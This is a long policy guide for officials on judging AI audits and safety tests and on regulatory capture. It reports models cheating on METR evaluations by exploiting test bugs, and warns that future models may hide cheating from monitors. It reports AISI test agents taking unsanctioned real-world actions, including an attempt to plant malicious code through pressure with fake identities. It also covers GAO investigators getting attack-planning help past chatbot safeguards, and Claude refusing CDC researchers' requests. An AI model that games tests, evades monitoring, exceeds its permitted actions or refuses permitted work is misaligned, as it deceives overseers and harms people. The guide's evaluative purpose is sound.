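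OpenAI divided its November work among four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they receive some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation requires, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved at different stages of training. Apollo Research will examine some unreleased models and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect one that covertly worked against the company. METR will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

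Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and correct faults. It will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That makes Goodfire partly a consultant, so officials shouldn't rely on it alone to judge methods it helped improve.

Four organisations are better than one because they bring different expertise and OpenAI would find it harder to influence them all. But OpenAI chose them and agreed a separate task with each, so one evaluator will seldom check another's results. An official could make the arrangement much stronger by asking METR or Apollo to repeat a random sample of the other's tests.

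### What the new laws would change

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, lets the state designate auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, so for some time suppliers may have no state-designated auditor to hire.

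Developers do not have to hire an IVO, and the state does not endorse the models that IVOs audit. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. That condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an IVO that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the company. As in Gujarat, a market rate can also be too low to pay for the work, so California's agency should ask how many hours and tests a fee covers.

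According to CIO Dive, the companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of that year's statutes. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises an earlier version of the bill, which restricted audits of a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. That version also barred auditors from retaliating against employees for some kinds of whistleblowing. Officials should confirm that both clauses are in the enacted text before relying on them.

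Congress is considering a much stronger scheme. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would create two audits. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside party every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

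Developers would still choose and pay both kinds of auditor. For the annual compliance audit, the bill forbids fees that depend on the result and bars an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a sales partnership like Accenture's would count. The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

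The bill does more to address editing. At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The IVO would also have to describe any limits on its access. The developer could redact the public version to protect, for example, trade secrets or cybersecurity, but the Under Secretary could read the full report and decide whether a redaction went too far. Developers could still press an IVO to soften its wording before it finished the report.

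The Under Secretary could also order an additional assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, and would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Revocation is a credible threat only if someone looks for bad audits, because a model can have poor safeguards for years without causing a disaster. Gujarat's auditors could similarly file false readings for years without losing their certificates. Regular random re-checks would find more of these cases than assessments ordered only after something looks wrong.

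The bill would shield licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Small nonprofits might refuse the work without that protection, but it removes one penalty for careless audits, so deterrence would depend more on the threat of losing a licence.

Fathom (2026) supports the bill because it would let licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. That flexibility is valuable because tests in this field go out of date quickly. But whether competition improves audits depends on who chooses the auditor. Gujarat's auditors competed on price and leniency because the factories chose them. Verifiers would have a stronger reason to compete on accuracy if the regulator assigned the work and gave more of it to those that did well in re-checks.

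LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action by 9 September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Six days later OpenAI endorsed parts of it, the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for third-party auditing of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill would preserve states' purchasing rules, so a state agency could still require a particular kind of audit from its suppliers.

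### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | An auditor doesn't lose a client's fee by reporting a failure | Reliance on the developer for access and free computing | In none of the three measures |
| Assignment by the state | Auditor shopping and the value of a lenient reputation | A shortage of auditors, and any wish of the government's for a particular answer | In none of the three, though the EU's AI Office can appoint experts for its own tests |
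| Licensing | Unqualified auditors; it also gives auditors something to lose | Leniency that nobody detects | SB 813 by voluntary designation, AB 1405 by registration, the FRONTIER Act by compulsory licence for IVOs |
| Re-checks | Carelessness and false results | Judgements that a second team can't reproduce | The FRONTIER Act, when the Under Secretary orders one |
| Cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a recent employer | Friendships, and a parent company's other business | An earlier version of AB 1405 |
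| Full reports to the regulator | Redactions that hide faults from officials | Changes made before the auditor finishes | The FRONTIER Act |

Re-checks, penalties and random assignment of auditors work best together. Suppose an auditor expects a lenient report to bring it $300,000 in repeat business, and a re-check would certainly expose the leniency. If the regulator re-checks 20% of audits, leniency loses money on average only if exposure costs the auditor more than $1.5m. Losing a licence could cost that much, but a warning letter would not. If the regulator also assigns the next auditor at random, a lenient report no longer brings repeat business, and even a modest penalty is enough to deter it.

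A government buyer can set up most of this by contract. It can choose the auditor from a list all bidders have seen, have each bidder pay a fixed fee into an account the agency controls, and receive the full report at the same time as the developer. It can also pay another evaluator to repeat a tenth of the tests, chosen at random after the auditor has finished.

### Which defects lower the weight of an audit, and which void it

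When officials void an audit, they return to the estimate they held before reading it. They treat the developer as having failed only if the developer hid the defect.

Give the audit less weight if:

- the developer chose the auditor alone, even if it paid a normal fee
- the auditor depends on the developer for free computing, unreleased models or future invitations
- the auditor's parent company sells or promotes the developer's products, but cannot direct the audit team
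- members of the audit team have close personal ties to the developer's staff and have disclosed them
- the developer's employees sat in on interviews
- the developer commented on a draft, and the auditor describes what it changed
- the public report has redactions, and the auditor confirms that they don't affect its conclusions.

Treat the audit as void if:

- the fee, or any part of it, depended on the result
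- the auditor and the developer have a direct financial stake in each other, such as shares
- the developer could block or rewrite the conclusions, and the official can't see the auditor's own version
- the developer won't say how many other audits it began or cancelled
- the contract stopped the auditor from reporting limits on its access
- the auditor was judging safeguards that it had designed itself, in which case only that part of the audit is void
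- the developer punished the auditor, or threatened to, over an unfavourable finding.

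## Comparing safety results from rival developers

An official who has weighed each developer's evidence separately may still have to choose between developers, or explain why one model faces restrictions and another doesn't. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, noted in 2024 that developers may publish competitors' test results beside their own to highlight where their models do better. It added that a lack of evaluation standards can make such results hard to interpret.

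A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Restate each developer's claim in the same terms.
2. Check that the tests behind the claims match.
3. Compare the results together with their uncertainty.
4. If the claims, the tests or the numbers don't allow a ranking, record that and don't make one.

### Restating danger levels

Officials can compare safety claims when each one states the system and version, the harmful act, who attempted it, what those people could have done without the model, the number of attempts, and how many succeeded. For example, a developer might replace "highly resistant to misuse" with "with its public safeguards on, version 2 gave usable instructions in 4 of 500 attempts by specialists who had an hour each". If the developer can't supply one of these details, officials can follow up on it.

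Claims about danger levels are the hardest to restate, because each company defines its own levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels, High and Critical, in three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, when connected to equipment, produces a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
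| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |
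| What OpenAI promises | Security controls during development and, for biology and cybersecurity, safeguards against misuse before release | To halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for models that could help people make known weapons, and CB-2 for novel ones. They resemble OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds but don't match them one to one. A model that could run equipment on its own to produce a known, regulated biological agent would be Critical under OpenAI's definitions, but would fall under CB-1 on Anthropic's scale because the agent is known. OpenAI also measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so an official would need to check Anthropic's baseline before treating High and CB-1 as equal.

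The consequences of reaching a threshold may differ too. OpenAI promises in its framework to halt at Critical, whereas in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. An official therefore can't assume that crossing CB-2 would stop Anthropic's development work, and should list the safeguards that Anthropic's current policy requires at each level.

Some ratings have no counterpart on the other company's scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, an area that Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 don't cover. Knowing that an Anthropic model is below CB-2 wouldn't help an official decide whether it is better at hacking than GPT-6 Astra.

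Companies may also require different amounts of proof before they apply a label. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that on 7 August the company had concluded only that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. By the release on 3 September, OpenAI said that Astra met the threshold. A cautious developer might apply its highest rating on suspicion, while a rival with the same results waits for proof.

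Definitions can also change between ratings. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. When OpenAI described its preparations for releasing Astra, it gave nearly the same two conditions for Critical as in 2025, but the first no longer specified that the model had tools. An official should use the definition in force on the date of each rating and ask which tools the model had.

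A high rating describes what a model could do and doesn't establish that the product is unsafe. OpenAI rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber Critical, but it released Astra broadly with stronger protections and limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Marking OpenAI down for the ratings alone would favour developers that test or publish less.

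### Matching the tests

Developers can describe the same danger in the same terms and still have tested for it in very different ways. Before comparing their numbers, an official should check that the tests had the same:

- *Model version.* A result from the spring may not describe the product on sale in November.
- *Safeguards.* With the filters off, a test measures what the model can do. With them on, it measures what a customer could get out of it.
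- *Tools and software.* A model that can browse the web and run code can do more than one that only answers questions. Software built for one developer's models can also put another's at a disadvantage, as probably happened when Anthropic tested OpenAI's in 2025.
- *Effort to make the model fail.* Sixty attempts by specialists with a day each are a much harder test than 60 prompts from a public list.
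- *Edition of the test.* On 22 September OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and added results on the new versions in an appendix. A rival's score on the old edition doesn't belong beside Astra's score on the new one.
- *Scoring rule.* Testers can agree on everything that happened in a test and still report very different results.

The scoring rule made an enormous difference when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take over it, that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It scored the results in three ways:

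| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | No range given |

Under the standard rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Someone promoting Sol could compare its 270 hours with the Claude models' standard scores and claim an enormous lead, but the comparison would be meaningless because the 270-hour figure was not calculated under the standard rule.

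The best rule for scoring cheating on a test depends on the decision the results will inform. An agency buying a coding assistant should count cheating as failure, because it would be paying for work that doesn't do what it asked. A regulator worried about hacking might learn more from the cheating, since finding a hole in a test environment takes skill. Both can use the results if the tester reports separately how many tasks the model completed properly, cheated on and failed.

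METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Evidence too uncertain to rank Sol against a Claude model could therefore still help determine whether Sol had reached a fixed threshold. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

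Ranking developers by how often their models cheat is also risky, because a low detected rate can mean either that a model is honest or that it hides its cheating. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents, which OpenAI then shared. It warned that much less visible misconduct in future models could mean they had learned to evade detection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model is easier to monitor if it writes out its intention to cheat. A developer can therefore look worse because it searches harder, so officials should compare how developers searched for cheating before they compare the results.

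### When zero failures is the weaker result

Suppose developers A and B run equivalent tests. A's safeguards hold in all 60 trials, and B's fail in three of 3,000. Although A's observed failure rate is lower, at zero against 0.1%, B has stronger evidence that its true rate is low because it ran far more trials.

The method for a clean audit puts the 95% upper bound on A's true failure rate at about 4.9%. For B, the bound is the rate at which three or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. If *m* is the number of failures expected in 3,000 trials, and failures are rare, then:

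*e*⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + *m*³/6) = 0.05

This gives *m* = 7.75, and dividing by 3,000 gives a bound of about 0.26%.

Two equally safe developers could easily produce these results. If A and B both had a true failure rate of 0.1%, A would have a 94% chance of completing 60 trials without a failure. If the official's limit is 0.5%, B has shown that it meets the limit, but A would need about 600 trials without a failure to show the same.

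The official has to set the limit first, because the same result can count for or against a developer depending on the limit. In the earlier example of a clean audit, a sound developer's safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts and an unsound one's once in 500. If the official starts with a 50% estimate that each developer is sound, A's result raises that estimate to only 53% at those rates, and B's lowers it to 4%. Under a looser standard, where sound safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts and unsound ones once in 50, A's result raises the estimate to 76% and B's raises it to almost 100%.

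If two developers had the same number of trials and few failures, a simple check can show whether luck could explain the difference between their results. If they are equally safe, each failure is as likely to be one developer's as the other's, like heads and tails in a series of coin tosses.

| Failures by one developer | Failures by the other | Chance of a split at least this uneven if they are equally safe |
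|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 73% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |
| 2 | 10 | 4% |
| 0 | 6 | 3% |

Even a careful official who makes many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. Four developers make six pairs, and comparing each pair on six dangers takes 36 comparisons. If all four were equally safe, a test that shows a false difference 5% of the time would still show about two on average. Very large tests can also detect real differences that are too small to matter. The official should decide in advance how big a gap would change the decision.

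### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help someone plan an attack. They chose the four using survey and web-traffic data, and randomly assigned two to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk. All four platforms' safeguards activated, for example by refusing requests or removing information. The investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, and GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

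GAO published the results on 18 November without revealing which platform produced which, but readers couldn't have ranked the platforms even with the names. Each platform was tested only once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. If one had refused for longer than another, the reason could have been better safeguards, an easier scenario or a less inventive investigator. Random assignment prevents investigators from giving a favoured platform the easy scenario, but with only one scenario per platform, it can't separate the platform's effect from the scenario's. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons.

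The failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. OpenAI said that three ChatGPT responses fell short of its policies, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* puts the number OpenAI reviewed at 325, which makes the failure rate less than 1%. GAO focused on the result of the whole exercise, which was usable information from every platform. The whole exercise is the better unit for this kind of danger because an attacker who gets what he needs can ignore the refusals.

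OpenAI also reran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report contained no independent check of these results. A rerun is an easier test than the original because an investigator working with the new model would react to its refusals instead of repeating old requests.

Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, and that all four companies said their products had improved since. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, added that it varies its moderation and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. A buyer should therefore test the current version through the kind of account its staff would use. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that Anthropic asked GAO for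 more detail so it could reproduce the results. GAO had good reason to keep its methods out of the public report, but sharing them confidentially would let companies check and fix the faults.

Anthropic's objection that GAO had no baseline is also sound. An official can't tell how much a platform added without knowing what the investigators could have found without AI. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The tests therefore can't show whether a platform has crossed a threshold based on how much help it adds, such as OpenAI's High level for biology.

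To compare the platforms, GAO would need to run each one through both scenarios several times, with different investigators taking them in random order. Five investigators would give ten sessions per platform, enough to reveal only large differences. If two platforms were equally weak, a split at least as uneven as ten successful attacks on one and five on the other would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A split at least as uneven as ten and eight would occur 47% of the time.

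The tests are more useful for judging each platform against a fixed minimum. If the minimum is that a skilled person can't obtain usable attack information within 12 hours, none of the four platforms met it in spring 2026. One failure is enough to show that a platform falls short.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered on 28 July 2026 that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations online. *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

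AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm.

Comparing Mythos 5's 17 unsanctioned actions with Sol's two exaggerates the evidence, because an agent that has taken one such action may take several more towards the same end. The number of runs is a better comparison. Both of Sol's actions came from one of the ten runs in which AISI found unsanctioned actions, which leaves nine for Mythos 5.

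| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | Under 1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If the runs were independent and the two models equally likely to take such actions, the chance that Sol accounted for at most one of the ten runs would be only about 2%. That would be fairly strong evidence that the models differ.

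But the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and other material online with instructions for reuse, and later agents found and used them. AISI said the actions came primarily from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. If five of the nine Mythos 5 runs would have been clean without that material, the comparison would be four runs against one, and chance would produce a result at least as favourable to Sol 25% of the time.

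The two models may also have faced different tasks. In some runs, AISI misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to wrongly treat the task as unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents broke them even with the correct prompt. Before ranking the models, an official needs to know how many of each model's runs had the faulty prompt and how many used each network. The first place to look for these figures is AISI's full technical report.

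The five models with no unsanctioned actions aren't necessarily safer. If AISI divided their 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine. A model that took unsanctioned actions in 28% of its runs, a higher rate than AISI observed for Mythos 5, would still have a 5% chance of completing nine runs without any. Some of the five may also not have been capable enough to attempt such actions.

These results justify a closer look at Mythos 5, but they don't establish that Anthropic is a less careful developer than OpenAI. AISI cautioned that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other conditions, and it plans an independent review with METR. Even without a ranking of the developers, an agency deploying either model as an agent should restrict and monitor its connections, because both models took unsanctioned actions when they had open internet access and no cyber filters.

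### When to rank and when to set a minimum

Ranking developers on safety makes sense when an official has to choose between them, the tests match, and the gap in results is unlikely to be luck and large enough to matter. Officials usually face this choice when awarding a contract to a single supplier. The agency can make the tests match by running them on every bidder's product in the same week, with the settings its staff would use. If the results are too close to separate the bidders, the agency should record a tie on safety and choose between the bidders on the other criteria.

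A rough ranking is also good enough for deciding which developer to inspect first, because a mistake wastes little more than staff time. AISI's results are a reasonable basis for examining Mythos 5 before Sol, but are too uncertain to justify restricting one and clearing the other.

A regulator deciding whether to clear a model should ask only whether it meets a fixed minimum. If the acceptable limit is a 1% failure rate and three developers' safeguards fail in 5%, 8% and 10% of trials, the regulator should clear none of the models, even the one with the lowest rate. A developer that meets the limit should not face restrictions because a rival does better. Regulators don't need to rank developers to enforce the law either, because they only have to determine whether each one did what the law required.

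A minimum standard has to specify the test conditions and the amount of proof required. An official might require 95% confidence that safeguards fail in no more than 0.5% of attempts by specialists who are given a day each. A developer could show this with about 600 trials and no failures, 950 trials and one failure, or 1,550 trials and three failures.

Developers gain little by exceeding a minimum safety standard, and a standard that was strict for last year's models may be lax for this year's. Regulators can announce dates for reviewing it. Buyers can reward better results by ranking the bidders that pass, as long as their tests match. If no bidder passes, the agency should narrow the use, for instance by removing internet access, and test again under those conditions before buying.

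## When the government depends on the firms it judges

Officials can weigh tests and audits correctly and still decide badly if their government needs something from the developer. A testing agency may want early access to the next model, a ministry may already depend on the product, and a head of government may see the company as an advantage over China.

### Five things a government may need

| What the government needs | How the need bends a judgement | What an official would notice |
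|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Testers soften or hold back bad findings so that the developer invites them again | Final reports are milder than drafts; testers drop a question after the developer objects |
| Information and expertise | Officials adopt the developer's idea of what is dangerous and look for nothing else | A draft standard repeats a developer's wording; nobody in the meeting can dispute a technical claim |
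| Staff | Officials go easy on a possible employer, or share the outlook of a former one | Job talks overlap with an open case |
| Services the state uses | The agency excuses faults because switching would be painful, or punishes a supplier it fears losing | Staff keep using a product after an order to stop; nobody has costed doing without it |
| Economic or military advantage | The government favours a national champion, or turns on a developer that restricts uses it wants | A memo on safeguards argues mainly from jobs, exports or foreign rivals |

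Governments can't easily avoid depending on AI firms for access and expertise. Hatheway notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that almost 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway concludes that the center's evaluations, however rigorous, are not independent of industry influence. Voluntary agreements give testers a reason to go easy on developers, though that doesn't prove they have done so.

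Staff moves between government and AI developers need the same care. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her move is not evidence that she favoured OpenAI while in office. People who understand the technology also move from developers into government, and a ban on such moves would deprive governments of expertise they badly need.

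### When dependence becomes capture

A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the firms it regulates. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because they have far more at stake than anyone else. If a rule would cost one company $100m and save 100 million citizens two dollars each, the company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying, but hardly any of the citizens will read the rule.

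In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model of the process, an agency knows more about a firm than the legislature does. The agency can't invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds, and the firm may reward it for doing so. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for disclosure, or by choosing rules that reduce what the firm gains from a hidden finding. An AI regulator could apply the second idea by clearing a model in stages, so that no single test result decides a whole product launch.

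In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that people allege capture too readily. They wanted accusers to show what the public interest required, that policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry had deliberately acted to cause that shift. A lenient decision alone doesn't prove capture, because officials can be lenient for good reasons or make mistakes without industry influence.

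The research on AI firms does not yet meet that standard. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in 2024 about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten influence over academics and nine managing the information that reaches policymakers. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals over others. The interviews show which channels of influence experts worry about, but they can't establish that lobbying weakened a particular rule.

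An official reviewing a case rarely needs to prove capture. It is enough to estimate how many bad findings would have reached the file.

### What missing findings do to a clean record

In the running example, ten of 100 sound developers and 70 of 100 unsound ones fail a test. Suppose government testers run the test but report only 60% of failures because they fear losing access. They stay silent about four of the ten sound developers that failed and 28 of the 70 unsound ones. The official sees no adverse finding for 94 sound developers and 58 unsound ones, so the likelihood ratio of a clean record is 94/58, or about 1.6, rather than 3 with full reporting. The estimated probability that a developer with a clean record is sound drops from 75% to 62%.

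If testers report a share *r* of failures, the likelihood ratio of a clean record is:

(100 − 10*r*) ÷ (100 − 70*r*)

| Share of failures reported | Sound developers with a clean record | Unsound developers with a clean record | Likelihood ratio | Estimate that the developer is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 30 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 90% | 91 | 37 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 60% | 94 | 58 | 1.6 | 62% |
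| 30% | 97 | 79 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 50% |

The first tenth of failures to go unreported does more damage than any later tenth, so even mild reluctance among testers to report failures matters. A reported failure still keeps its full weight as evidence. Six sound developers and 42 unsound ones would have a reported failure, so the chance that a developer with one is sound is still 12.5%. If testers report only the worst failures, a reported failure deserves even more weight.

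The 60% is invented, but an agency can measure its own figure. Somebody outside the testing team can check a sample of test logs to see which failures were reported to the decision-maker. If the logs contain 20 failures and 12 of them appear in the reports, the share is 60%. The logs won't show failures that testers avoided by skipping a test, so the reviewer should also compare the tests the team planned with those it ran.

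Unequal dependence also distorts comparisons between rivals. Suppose the government relies heavily on developer A and hardly at all on developer B, so testers report 60% of A's failures and all of B's. If both developers are unsound, there is a 41% chance that A's record looks clean while B's shows a failure (58% × 70%), and a 13% chance of the reverse (42% × 30%). The comparison would therefore favour A about three times as often as B, even though the two are equally unsound.

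If both records are clean, the official can correct for this by putting A at 62% and B at 75%. The correction doesn't help much when A looks clean and B has failed, because B really did fail. In that case the official needs to see A's test logs before ranking the two.

### The UK institute's lost access

The UK's AISI has money and expertise but no right to test a model before release, so it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most powerful models.

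Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access first. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A US official said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

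That security concern is reasonable, since a model that can find software flaws is dangerous to anyone who hasn't yet fixed them. But it left British officials with the same problem for longer. UK officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

Access returned in October. AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. He had lobbied for the change and said a summit with King Charles III had helped secure it. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

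An official should draw no conclusion about Mythos 5.1 from the lack of a pre-release AISI result. Anthropic gave no foreign organisation access, so the result would have been missing whether or not the model was safe. It is harder to tell whether AISI will report less freely now that it knows access can end. It has reported damaging findings under voluntary access before, including unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's own hacking tests. That is a reason not to assume heavy suppression, but AISI could test for it properly by having an outsider compare its logs and reports from before and after September.

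### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Dependence can also make a government harsher. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

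On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

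The Pentagon argues that a supplier that reserves the right to refuse lawful uses might refuse a commander in the middle of an operation, and that people could die as a result. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the Pentagon must be able to demand certainty from a supplier it depends on. The Pentagon also cannot easily check how a model will behave. At the appeal hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

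Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI makes possible. Its restrictions were contract terms it had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its view, the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the dispute.

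Two courts have since reached different results under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company a hearing and misused a procurement law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. A four-page memorandum contained the government's whole rationale. The government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

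On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in that case covers a risk from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the statute did require malice.

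The courts even drew different lessons from the same 2025 incident, in which Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit treated the refusals as evidence that the model might fail during an operation. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Officials weighing such an incident should ask which version refused and whether the version they are being offered still does.

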